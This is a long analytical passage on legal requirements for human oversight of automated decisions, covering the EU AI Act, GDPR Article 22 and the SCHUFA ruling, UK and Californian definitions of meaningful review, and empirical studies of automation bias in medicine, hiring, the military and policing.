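South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, with a start date of 22 January 2026. The act regulates "high-impact" AI, including systems that evaluate people for jobs. Businesses must have people manage and supervise these systems, but the act does not list what a supervisor must be able to do. Its duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that merely uses another company's hiring tool may therefore have no duty to have anyone supervise it, which would leave a wider gap than in the EU.

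Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, divided duties between developers and deployers much as the EU does, but focused mainly on discrimination. It let rejected applicants appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The supermarket chain would not have needed a recruiter to watch the tool, only someone to review rejections when applicants appealed. Reviewing only appeals saves a lot of staff time but misses errors that applicants cannot see, such as a low score for a career gap. Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start in August 2025, so the 2024 text is more useful as a model for drafters than as a guide to employers' current duties there.

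Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws.

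An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. But even a threatened lawsuit can make a legislature delay or soften a law. One national rule would spare companies from following fifty different ones, which is a benefit if the national rule requires some supervision. If Congress displaced state laws without replacing them, a rejected applicant could lose a right to human review.

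### Whether Article 14 asks too much of people

Walter objected that the draft of Article 14 did not reflect how often people fail to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. Walter wanted the Act to rely on human oversight only where it had been shown to work in tests, done as part of the checks before a system goes on sale.

Article 14 names automation bias, so Walter goes too far in saying that the Act gives no consideration to human error. But the article only requires that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of the bias, and a recruiter can know about it and still defer to the score. The ability to interpret the output has a similar limit. In an experiment Walter cites, explanations helped people notice that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback on past decisions did. The supermarket chain could give its recruiters feedback on the managers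 it hired, but it would never learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

The best reply is that Article 14 regulates design. The provider must make supervision possible but does not have to guarantee that supervisors will catch every error. The wording supports this, because the system must "enable" people to do the five things, and only where appropriate and proportionate. Oversight is also meant to deal in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. On this reading, recruiters' mistakes are not a reason to criticise Article 14.

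The reply is probably right as an interpretation of the law. But engineers test brakes with realistic reaction times, and they would reject a brake that worked only for drivers who never got tired. A provider should likewise have to show that ordinary recruiters with a realistic workload can find and correct a reasonable share of the tool's errors. The Act may already allow an authority to ask for this. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to choose suitable safeguards, using measures and thresholds set in advance. It does not expressly require the tests to include the supervisors, but the standards or guidelines could add this requirement.

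Without such tests, authorities will have to rely on paperwork. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained a supervisor, but can hardly verify that this person is able to overrule the system when it is wrong. The supermarket chain could show an inspector a named recruiter, a training certificate and a working override button. The inspector would learn more by adding some wrongly scored applications to the recruiter's pile and counting how many the recruiter corrected.

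## Defining human review so that a signature is not enough

Some laws protect people only against decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation can escape such a law by having an employee approve each decision, even after only a brief look. Suppose the supermarket chain's hiring tool marks 2,800 applicants for rejection, and a recruiter selects all the names and clicks "confirm". The chain can then argue that a person rejected them. The recruiter's click didn't help the applicants, and it may have taken away rights they would otherwise have had.

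*Humanwashing* gives two European examples of this incentive. The proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim a human in the loop without saying what that person did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, attaches some of its rights to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a category that, according to the paper, will probably exclude most AI systems. The paper overstates how far this limits the right of access. People can ask to see their data whether or not a decision was solely automated, but an organisation is only certain to owe them information about the system's logic if it was.

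### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

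There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The quality of human review therefore matters at two points. Before the decision, it determines whether Article 22 applies. Afterwards, it determines whether the right to human intervention is useful, because a rejected applicant gains little if a second employee clicks "confirm" again. Article 22 doesn't define what the person has to do at either point.

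### How a credit score became a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered a version of this problem in which two organisations shared the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

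If that was right, Article 22 did not cover SCHUFA. The court went through the article's three conditions to decide whether it did.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court found the concept broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the German court had described the scores as automated.
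3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score was therefore itself a decision when it played a "determining role" in whether someone got credit. A bank employee's later use of the score could not change how SCHUFA had produced it.

The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because banks generally don't have that information. OQ would therefore be unable to get the explanation she had a right to. Because the score does count as a decision, SCHUFA's scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

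The ruling makes it much harder to split a decision in two and place a person only in the second half. But the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks used the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out. Another agency could try to show that its customers weigh its scores against other evidence. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

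To tell whether a bank officer is reviewing a machine's scores or only approving them, an authority has to find out what the officer does with a file, especially one that contains evidence against the score. The rate of agreement isn't enough, because an officer who agrees with 98% of scores may be copying them, or may be checking each file carefully and finding that the scores are usually right.

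It is also less clear how the ruling applies within a single organisation. The supermarket chain runs the hiring tool itself and can't send applicants to another company for an explanation the way SCHUFA did, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker. The argument about the determining role still applies, because a low score that leads almost automatically to rejection affects an applicant just as much whoever calculated it.

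### Whether the EU's data reforms change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a companion to the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. One would make clear that an organisation can rely on the exceptions in Article 22 even if a person could have made the decision. Applicants to the supermarket chain can currently argue that automated rejection isn't "necessary" for a contract because recruiters could read the CVs. Under the Commission's wording, that argument would probably fail.

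AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the proposal moves away from the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that such decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality.

National governments seem to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a negotiating note from June, lists many simplifications to the GDPR, none concerning automated decisions. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their position on 21 October. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own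 position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The court's interpretation of Article 22 therefore still applies, and the governments' position would probably leave the article unchanged. Negotiators could bring back the Commission's wording, but neither version would define adequate human review.

### The British and Californian definitions

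Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This raises a question close to the one in SCHUFA, because a recruiter who relies entirely on a profile may not be meaningfully involved even after opening every file.

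The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They can use this power to update the definition as technology changes, but a government could also use it to declare a weak procedure adequate.

The same Act made automation easier. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British employer therefore has less to gain from pretending that a person decided, because full automation is usually lawful. But applicants have less protection before the decision and depend more on the review they can request afterwards, and the Act doesn't specify how thorough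 that review must be.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. The state's privacy agency completed them in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, where a business uses technology to replace human decision-making or substantially replace it. A business can avoid these rules by involving a person, but that person must:

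- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The recruiter who confirmed 2,800 rejections with one click clearly fails the second condition. A recruiter who reads each CV alongside its score passes if they understand the score and can reject it. A recruiter who glances at each CV for five seconds is a borderline case, because the regulations don't set a minimum time and an authority would have to argue that a glance is not an analysis.

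An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. The agency dropped this after businesses objected. As a result, California's test is mainly about what the reviewer did, whereas the SCHUFA test is about how much the result depended on the score. A bank officer who studied a whole file and concluded that the credit score should decide the outcome would probably satisfy California's conditions. But if the bank's officers nearly always reached that conclusion, the score could still be a decision under EU law.

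### Cigna's doctors

Even a qualified reviewer with full authority can sign off on decisions while barely reviewing them. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected certain claims. Its software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it. Where they didn't match, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

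Cigna responded that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care. This is a fair point about immediate harm, but the patient could still get the bill. Whether the software was AI makes little difference to the review, since a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a sorting tool as easily as that of a neural network.

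Licensed doctors approved these refusals, so a law requiring only their approval would not have prevented them. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

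The law sets no minimum review time, but it names the material that the doctor has to consider, and a doctor can't consider that material in 1.2 seconds. An inspector can then check whether the doctor opened the file, which is much easier than judging whether the doctor thought hard enough. However, the law has limited reach because state insurance rules generally do not apply to health plans that American employers fund themselves.

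### A test for real review

These texts support six questions that a drafter could write into a definition:

- **Information:** Did the reviewer have the evidence about this person, as well as the machine's output? Both Californian laws require reviewers to look beyond the output.
- **Competence:** Could the reviewer interpret the output and judge the subject matter? California's privacy regulations require the first, and its health law the second.
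- **Authority:** Could the reviewer change the result, in practice as well as on paper? The EDPS notes that staff may hold back from an override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.
- **Time:** Could the reviewer examine the evidence in the time available? None of these laws sets a minimum, but the duty to consider particular evidence implies one.
- **Independence:** Could the reviewer reach a different conclusion from the machine's? The British question about profiling and the determining role in SCHUFA both point to this.
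- **Record:** Can the organisation show what the reviewer examined and why they decided as they did? The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles.

Reviewers also need to be independent of pressure from their employer. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who is free to disagree with the software may therefore still share its bias if that bias suits the employer.

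Suppose a patient with persistent bone pain has a blood test for vitamin D deficiency, and the insurer's software recommends refusing payment because the diagnosis isn't on its list for that test. The table shows two reviews of this claim. The nominal one is loosely based on the reports about Cigna.

| Question | Nominal review | Adequate review |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The doctor sees a claim number and a proposed refusal | The doctor reads the symptoms, earlier results and the reason for ordering the test |
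| Competence | The doctor is licensed but doesn't know why the software flagged the claim | The doctor knows the software's rule and when the test is useful |
| Authority | The doctor can approve payment but must justify every approval to a manager | The doctor can approve payment without permission |
| Time | About a second, in a batch | Long enough to read the file, with more time for unclear cases |
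| Independence | The doctor starts from the refusal and has a target for claims closed | The doctor forms a view before seeing the recommendation and has no target for refusals |
| Record | The doctor's name on a standard letter | A short reason based on the patient's file, and a log of what the doctor opened |

The second doctor may still refuse to pay, for instance because the patient had the same test a week earlier. The review would still be adequate, because evidence in the file could have changed the result.

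A review that fails any of the first five questions should normally count as nominal. To help the patient, a doctor needs both the power to approve payment and more than a second to review the claim. A missing record is different, since a doctor can review a claim properly and forget to write it down. But the insurer then can't prove that the review was proper, and it is fairer for the insurer to bear that risk than the patient, who can't see inside the process.

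Written reasons are also easy to fake. The software that recommended the refusal could generate a plausible paragraph for each of 300,000 patients, and the doctor could sign those in batches too. An inspector should compare the reasons with the access logs, which show whether the doctor opened each file and how long it stayed open.

The law must also settle who has to prove that a review was real. In 2017, Durham's police began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. According to the EDPS, officers kept the final decision but often followed the rating. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. A legislature could turn this advice into a rule that a decision counts as automated unless the organisation shows that the review passed the test.

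### Whether strict definitions push firms to full automation

Real review costs more than a signature because it takes more of doctors' time. Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A law that no longer accepts a signature could therefore reduce the human control it was meant to protect, because a company may drop its reviewers, automate every decision and deal only with the people who complain.

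This loses very little where the review was nominal, because the machine was already making the decisions. Once a company admits that, it has to follow the rules on automated decisions, which in the EU means satisfying one of Article 22's exceptions and providing the safeguards that come with it. The applicants the recruiter rejected with one click would be better off if the chain called the rejections automated. The company also couldn't point to a reviewer when the system made a mistake, so it would have more reason to test the system.

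The objection is stronger when reviews are hurried but useful. A recruiter who spends thirty seconds on each CV might fail a strict test and still rescue some good applicants. If the chain replaces that recruiter with full automation, those applicants lose out, and many may never know to complain.

A legislature can reserve the most serious decisions for people, as California did for medical necessity. For other decisions, it can reduce what a company gains by claiming that a person was involved. For example, it could give people an explanation and a right to contest any significant decision that relies heavily on a machine's output, whether or not somebody reviewed it first. The chain could then keep its recruiter's thirty-second review, but it would owe applicants the same rights with or without it. This approach would cover far more decisions than the present rules and cost companies more,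 and California's agency gave up a similar idea when it narrowed its draft.

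## Finding out whether supervisors catch the machine's errors

A reviewer can have the file, the time and the authority to overrule a machine and still miss its mistakes. Lawmakers who require human review usually defend it on grounds of rights and dignity. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require or recommend human review, and points out that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that it works.

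### Green's survey of 41 policies

Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of American software: tools that estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child neglect. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation, reading academic and press coverage, and looking up manuals from vendors and agencies. Green then sorted them by the main principle in each:

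- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's directive does for high-impact decisions.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

The survey is a good guide to the wording lawmakers used at the time, but its counts don't mean much. Eleven of the twenty laws in the first group are EU data protection laws or national versions of them, so they largely repeat one idea.

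Green first finds that people do the required supervision poorly. Green compared what the 41 policies expect of people with existing research on how people use algorithms, but did not test any of the policies. Nominal human review is enough to get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions. Officials with discretion often accept an algorithm's wrong advice and reject its correct advice. The policies on "meaningful" input expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help people understand the algorithm, and that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

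The second finding is that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

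These cases show officials using human oversight as a defence. They do not prove that the policies keep bad systems in use, because Wisconsin and Detroit might have kept the software without that defence. Part of the second finding would hold even if the first were wrong because, as Green notes, even a reliable reviewer would draw blame away from the leaders who chose the system. This is one reason Green would rather have public institutions justify and approve the system.

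The first finding is easier to test. Walter's comparison of a machine working alone with the same machine plus a reviewer is the right test of a rule that requires review. Many studies instead compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't. Those studies can help a hospital decide whether to buy the machine, but they can't show whether the law should require someone to check its output.

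### Knee scans and mammograms

One trial allows both comparisons. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check 200 MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. The order of the two readings was random. The advantage of this crossover design is that it compares each clinician with themselves. The correct answer came from surgery or, for patients who had none, from a panel of three senior specialists.

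With the AI's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had helped to remove most of them, not the chance that a wrong diagnosis will mislead a clinician. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites it as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing, but the trial's breakdown of outcomes, shown here per 1,000 readings, gives a fuller picture.

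| | AI right (909 readings) | AI wrong (91 readings) | All readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right without AI | 802 | 70 | 872 |
| Clinician right with AI | 903 | 61 | 964 |

When the AI was wrong, automation bias lowered the clinicians' accuracy from 77% to 67%. But the AI alone would have made 91 errors per 1,000 readings, while the clinicians who saw its diagnoses made 36. They corrected 61 of its errors (67%) and changed six of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. So a rule requiring a clinician to check this AI would have prevented more than half of its errors.

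The 45.5% may also overstate the bias. The researchers counted as bias every change from right to wrong after a wrong AI diagnosis, which happened in about 17 of every 1,000 readings. But in about eight of every 1,000, the clinician changed from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong, which its advice can hardly explain. People sometimes change their minds when they read a difficult scan twice, regardless of the AI's advice, and this probably explains some of the 17 changes.

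More worryingly, the clinicians did not notice the bias. The researchers had shown them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely, yet all 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. This suggests that supervisors may not have the awareness that the AI Act asks of them, even when they know that the AI makes mistakes.

This AI was wrong on 9% of scans. If its error rate fell below about 1%, and the clinicians still caught 67% of its errors and changed 0.7% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones, their review would add more errors than it removed. The catch rate would probably change, though, because a better system's mistakes may be harder to see.

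Radiologists reading mammograms did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

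The two studies may differ because of how participants got to know the system. The knee clinicians saw some of its mistakes in advance and a confidence level beside each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists began with a run of correct suggestions. Supervisors of a real system mostly see it get things right, so the mammogram experiment is probably more realistic in that respect, but less so in that 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. It also compares how the radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done without the system.

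In a study by Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, explanations did little to help clinicians catch a biased AI model's errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when its predictions came with explanations. With a standard model's predictions and explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points. This supports Green's doubts about explanations, because the clinicians could not use them well enough to tell a sound model from a biased one.

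### Discrimination in hiring and lending

Supervisors may also have to catch discrimination, which nobody can see in a single decision. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in the experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS later cited. For the resulting paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay.

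The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each compared 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, with the fair software, the generic software or neither. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

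The professionals did not defer to the software much. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair and generic versions equally. Still, the software changed who got chosen. Professionals without software favoured women, and the fair version removed that preference. The generic version led them to discriminate against women and Italians, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

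So a biased system can do harm without much automation bias, because a slight influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but the experiment compared professionals who had the software with professionals who had none. If the generic software had made every choice itself, it would probably have discriminated more than people who ignored it almost half the time. The result is therefore a strong reason not to give recruiters a biased tool, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring them to review the output of one their employer already uses.

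Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the software than by making their own choices, yet those who had it earned no more than those who didn't. Always following it might help less in a real company. The researchers trained the software on the same applicants that the professionals later chose from, so its advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

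In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred applicants of certain races. They too concluded that biased recommendations limit people's agency. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people checked the software's output.

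An authority would find this harder to measure in a real company. In the experiment, the better hire was the candidate who got more sums right. A real employer has no such score for the applicants it rejects, and people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a reviewer at the company that uses a tool has to accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the answer is unclear, it is hard to tell whether the software misled a reviewer or the reviewer took a different view. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. An inspector who wants to measure what share of hiring software's errors reviewers catch therefore has to decide first what counts as an error.

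### Identifying aircraft

For military decisions, the largest experiment is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then got a suggestion from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned whether the suggestion was right.

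How often people changed their answer after advice from the algorithm depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it. If so, a short introductory course might make supervisors rely on a system more, which would be a problem for laws that require only some "AI literacy". But the experiment didn't train anybody, so this is a guess.

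A changed answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the algorithm was often right. To measure errors, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong advice from the algorithm, compared with 18.2% for the others.

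This is encouraging for armed forces that rely on a trained officer's judgment. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly developers had tested the adviser, and changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested one. But the researchers can't show that military training made the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did answered three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. None of the cadets had to decide in combat or live with the consequences.

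Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, much more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. For the public, it is a share of 1,592 rounds, which is about the number of all easy rounds with advice from the algorithm, including those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If those rounds were included, someone who was already right and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

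Accidents have happened both when the machine was wrong and when it was right. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. A rule that simply encourages officers to overrule the machine might prevent accidents like those of 2003 but could make one like that of 1988 more likely.

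These experiments may also make supervisors look better than they would be at work. About half the suggestions were wrong, and participants made only ten decisions each. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Spatola (2026) similarly reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A 12-minute experiment can't detect this growing reliance, let alone a loss of skill over years.

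### Overrides in courts, police forces and child welfare

Field studies cover real work, with actual caseloads and managers. American judges can depart from risk scores and often do. Their overrides have tended to put more people in jail, which the research Walter cited also found. Green adds that, in several studies, judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These studies compare what judges decided with what the algorithm recommended, so they come closer than most to the question a mandate raises.

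Police have made the opposite mistake from the judges, deferring to the software too much rather than too little. Officers in London trusted face-recognition matches far more than the software's record justified, and the investigators in Detroit acted on a match that was clearly wrong. The rule was much the same as in court, where a person also made the final decision. A likely reason for the difference is that people follow or override the software depending on which choice their job already pushes them towards. A judge gets blamed for releasing someone who commits a crime, while an officer looking for a suspect wants a match.

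Allegheny County's child-welfare staff did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The algorithm predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score when deciding which reports to investigate. The county gives its supervisors full discretion over these decisions. The staff probably also had something to check the score against, because a report of neglect describes what is happening to a particular child. An officer comparing two blurred faces has little evidence beyond the images the software has already compared.

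Green mentions this result only briefly and contrasts it with evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. The result comes from only one service, so it cannot show that review usually works, but it does show that supervisors can catch errors under real working conditions. Green's general conclusion gives this too little weight. The evidence is much stronger for the claim that supervision is unreliable than for the claim that it achieves nothing.

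The number of overrides is a poor measure of the share of the machine's errors that supervisors catch. In the Polish job centres, an adviser who trusted the algorithm would have kept the category it assigned, and so would an adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides. Only the first would have shown automation bias, and training against it would not have helped the second.

A high number of overrides doesn't prove much either. Green notes that some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often, which gives organisations a reason to get reviewers to disagree more often. Green also argues that an agency should improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. That is sensible if the algorithm is bad, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether the overrides were right. To find out, somebody has to establish the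 correct answer for a sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the machine.

### When a person and a machine do better together

In the knee trial, the AI alone was right on about 91% of scans, the clinicians alone on 87%, and the two together on 96%. The combination did better because they made different mistakes. The AI and the unaided clinician were both wrong in only about 2% of readings, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right about 98% of the time, and the clinicians came surprisingly close to that.

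The clinicians may have done so well because they had information the AI lacked. They saw each patient's medical history next to the scan, while the AI had learned only from scans. In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the software the same facts about each applicant. The professionals could add little except their own preferences, and they did no better with the software than without it. Anyone who drafts a duty to review should therefore consider what information the reviewer will have that the AI lacks.

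People can check a machine that is more accurate than they are overall if they are better than it on some cases and can tell which ones those are. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were right on 79.0% of scans when working alone, well below the AI's accuracy. With the AI's help they were right on 95.5%, which is above the AI's own accuracy. This counts against one of Green's arguments, because Green, like Bainbridge, doubts that people can check a system that outperforms them.

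Wang and colleagues also found that clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it when its output fell in part of the uncertain range. Clinicians who saw the output were almost always right when the AI's confidence was fairly high either way. Despite the average gain, patients in that part of the uncertain range would, as a group, have been better off if the clinician had never seen the AI's answer.

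Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a short answer, such as whether a ligament is torn or which applicant to hire. Supervisors may find it harder to catch errors in a long, fluent case summary written by a language model, because there is no single answer to compare with their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The knee clinicians' catch rate may therefore not carry over to such systems.

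### Comparing places with and without a mandate

None of these studies compares organisations that are legally required to supervise their AI systems with similar organisations that are not. The experiments show what people can do under conditions set by the researchers, which a law may not create. The clinicians in the knee-scan study had unlimited time for each scan, but a hospital could obey a law requiring review and still give its clinicians too many scans to reach a 67% catch rate. Field studies examine people under real workloads, but they usually cover one agency or one type of decision, and every official in them already had the power to overrule the machine.

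A mandate also affects which systems organisations buy. An agency that has to pay for reviewers might decide that a mediocre algorithm isn't worth the money. Or, as Green fears, it might buy a worse algorithm than it otherwise would because having reviewers makes the system look safe. Experiments with individual reviewers can't measure either effect, though either could easily matter more than the share of errors that reviewers catch.

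Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision for systems rated Level III and above. Systems just below that threshold have about the same impact as those just above it, so the two groups could be compared. There may be too few systems near the threshold, though, since the immigration department's seven published assessments all came out at Level II.

The AI Act could provide a larger one. Researchers could measure how many errors get past recruiters before and after the Act's supervision duties start in December 2027, and compare new hiring tools with the older ones that stay exempt. The comparison would be imperfect because providers choose whether to redesign a tool, and those that avoid it may already have worse tools. Researchers also need figures from before the duties apply, and have about a year left to collect them.

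## Keeping supervisors able to judge without the machine

The clinicians in the knee trial caught two-thirds of the AI's errors because they had learned to read scans without it. A hospital that uses such a system for ten years will also employ clinicians who have seldom read a scan without AI, and a trial of a few weeks can't measure how many errors these clinicians would catch.

Over those years, people may lose a skill, keep it but stop making the effort to use it, or never acquire it because the machine did the work while they were supposed to be learning. A drafter needs to know which is happening, because the remedies differ. Practice helps someone who is rusty but does much less for someone who has stopped paying attention.

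### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera on a flexible tube. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

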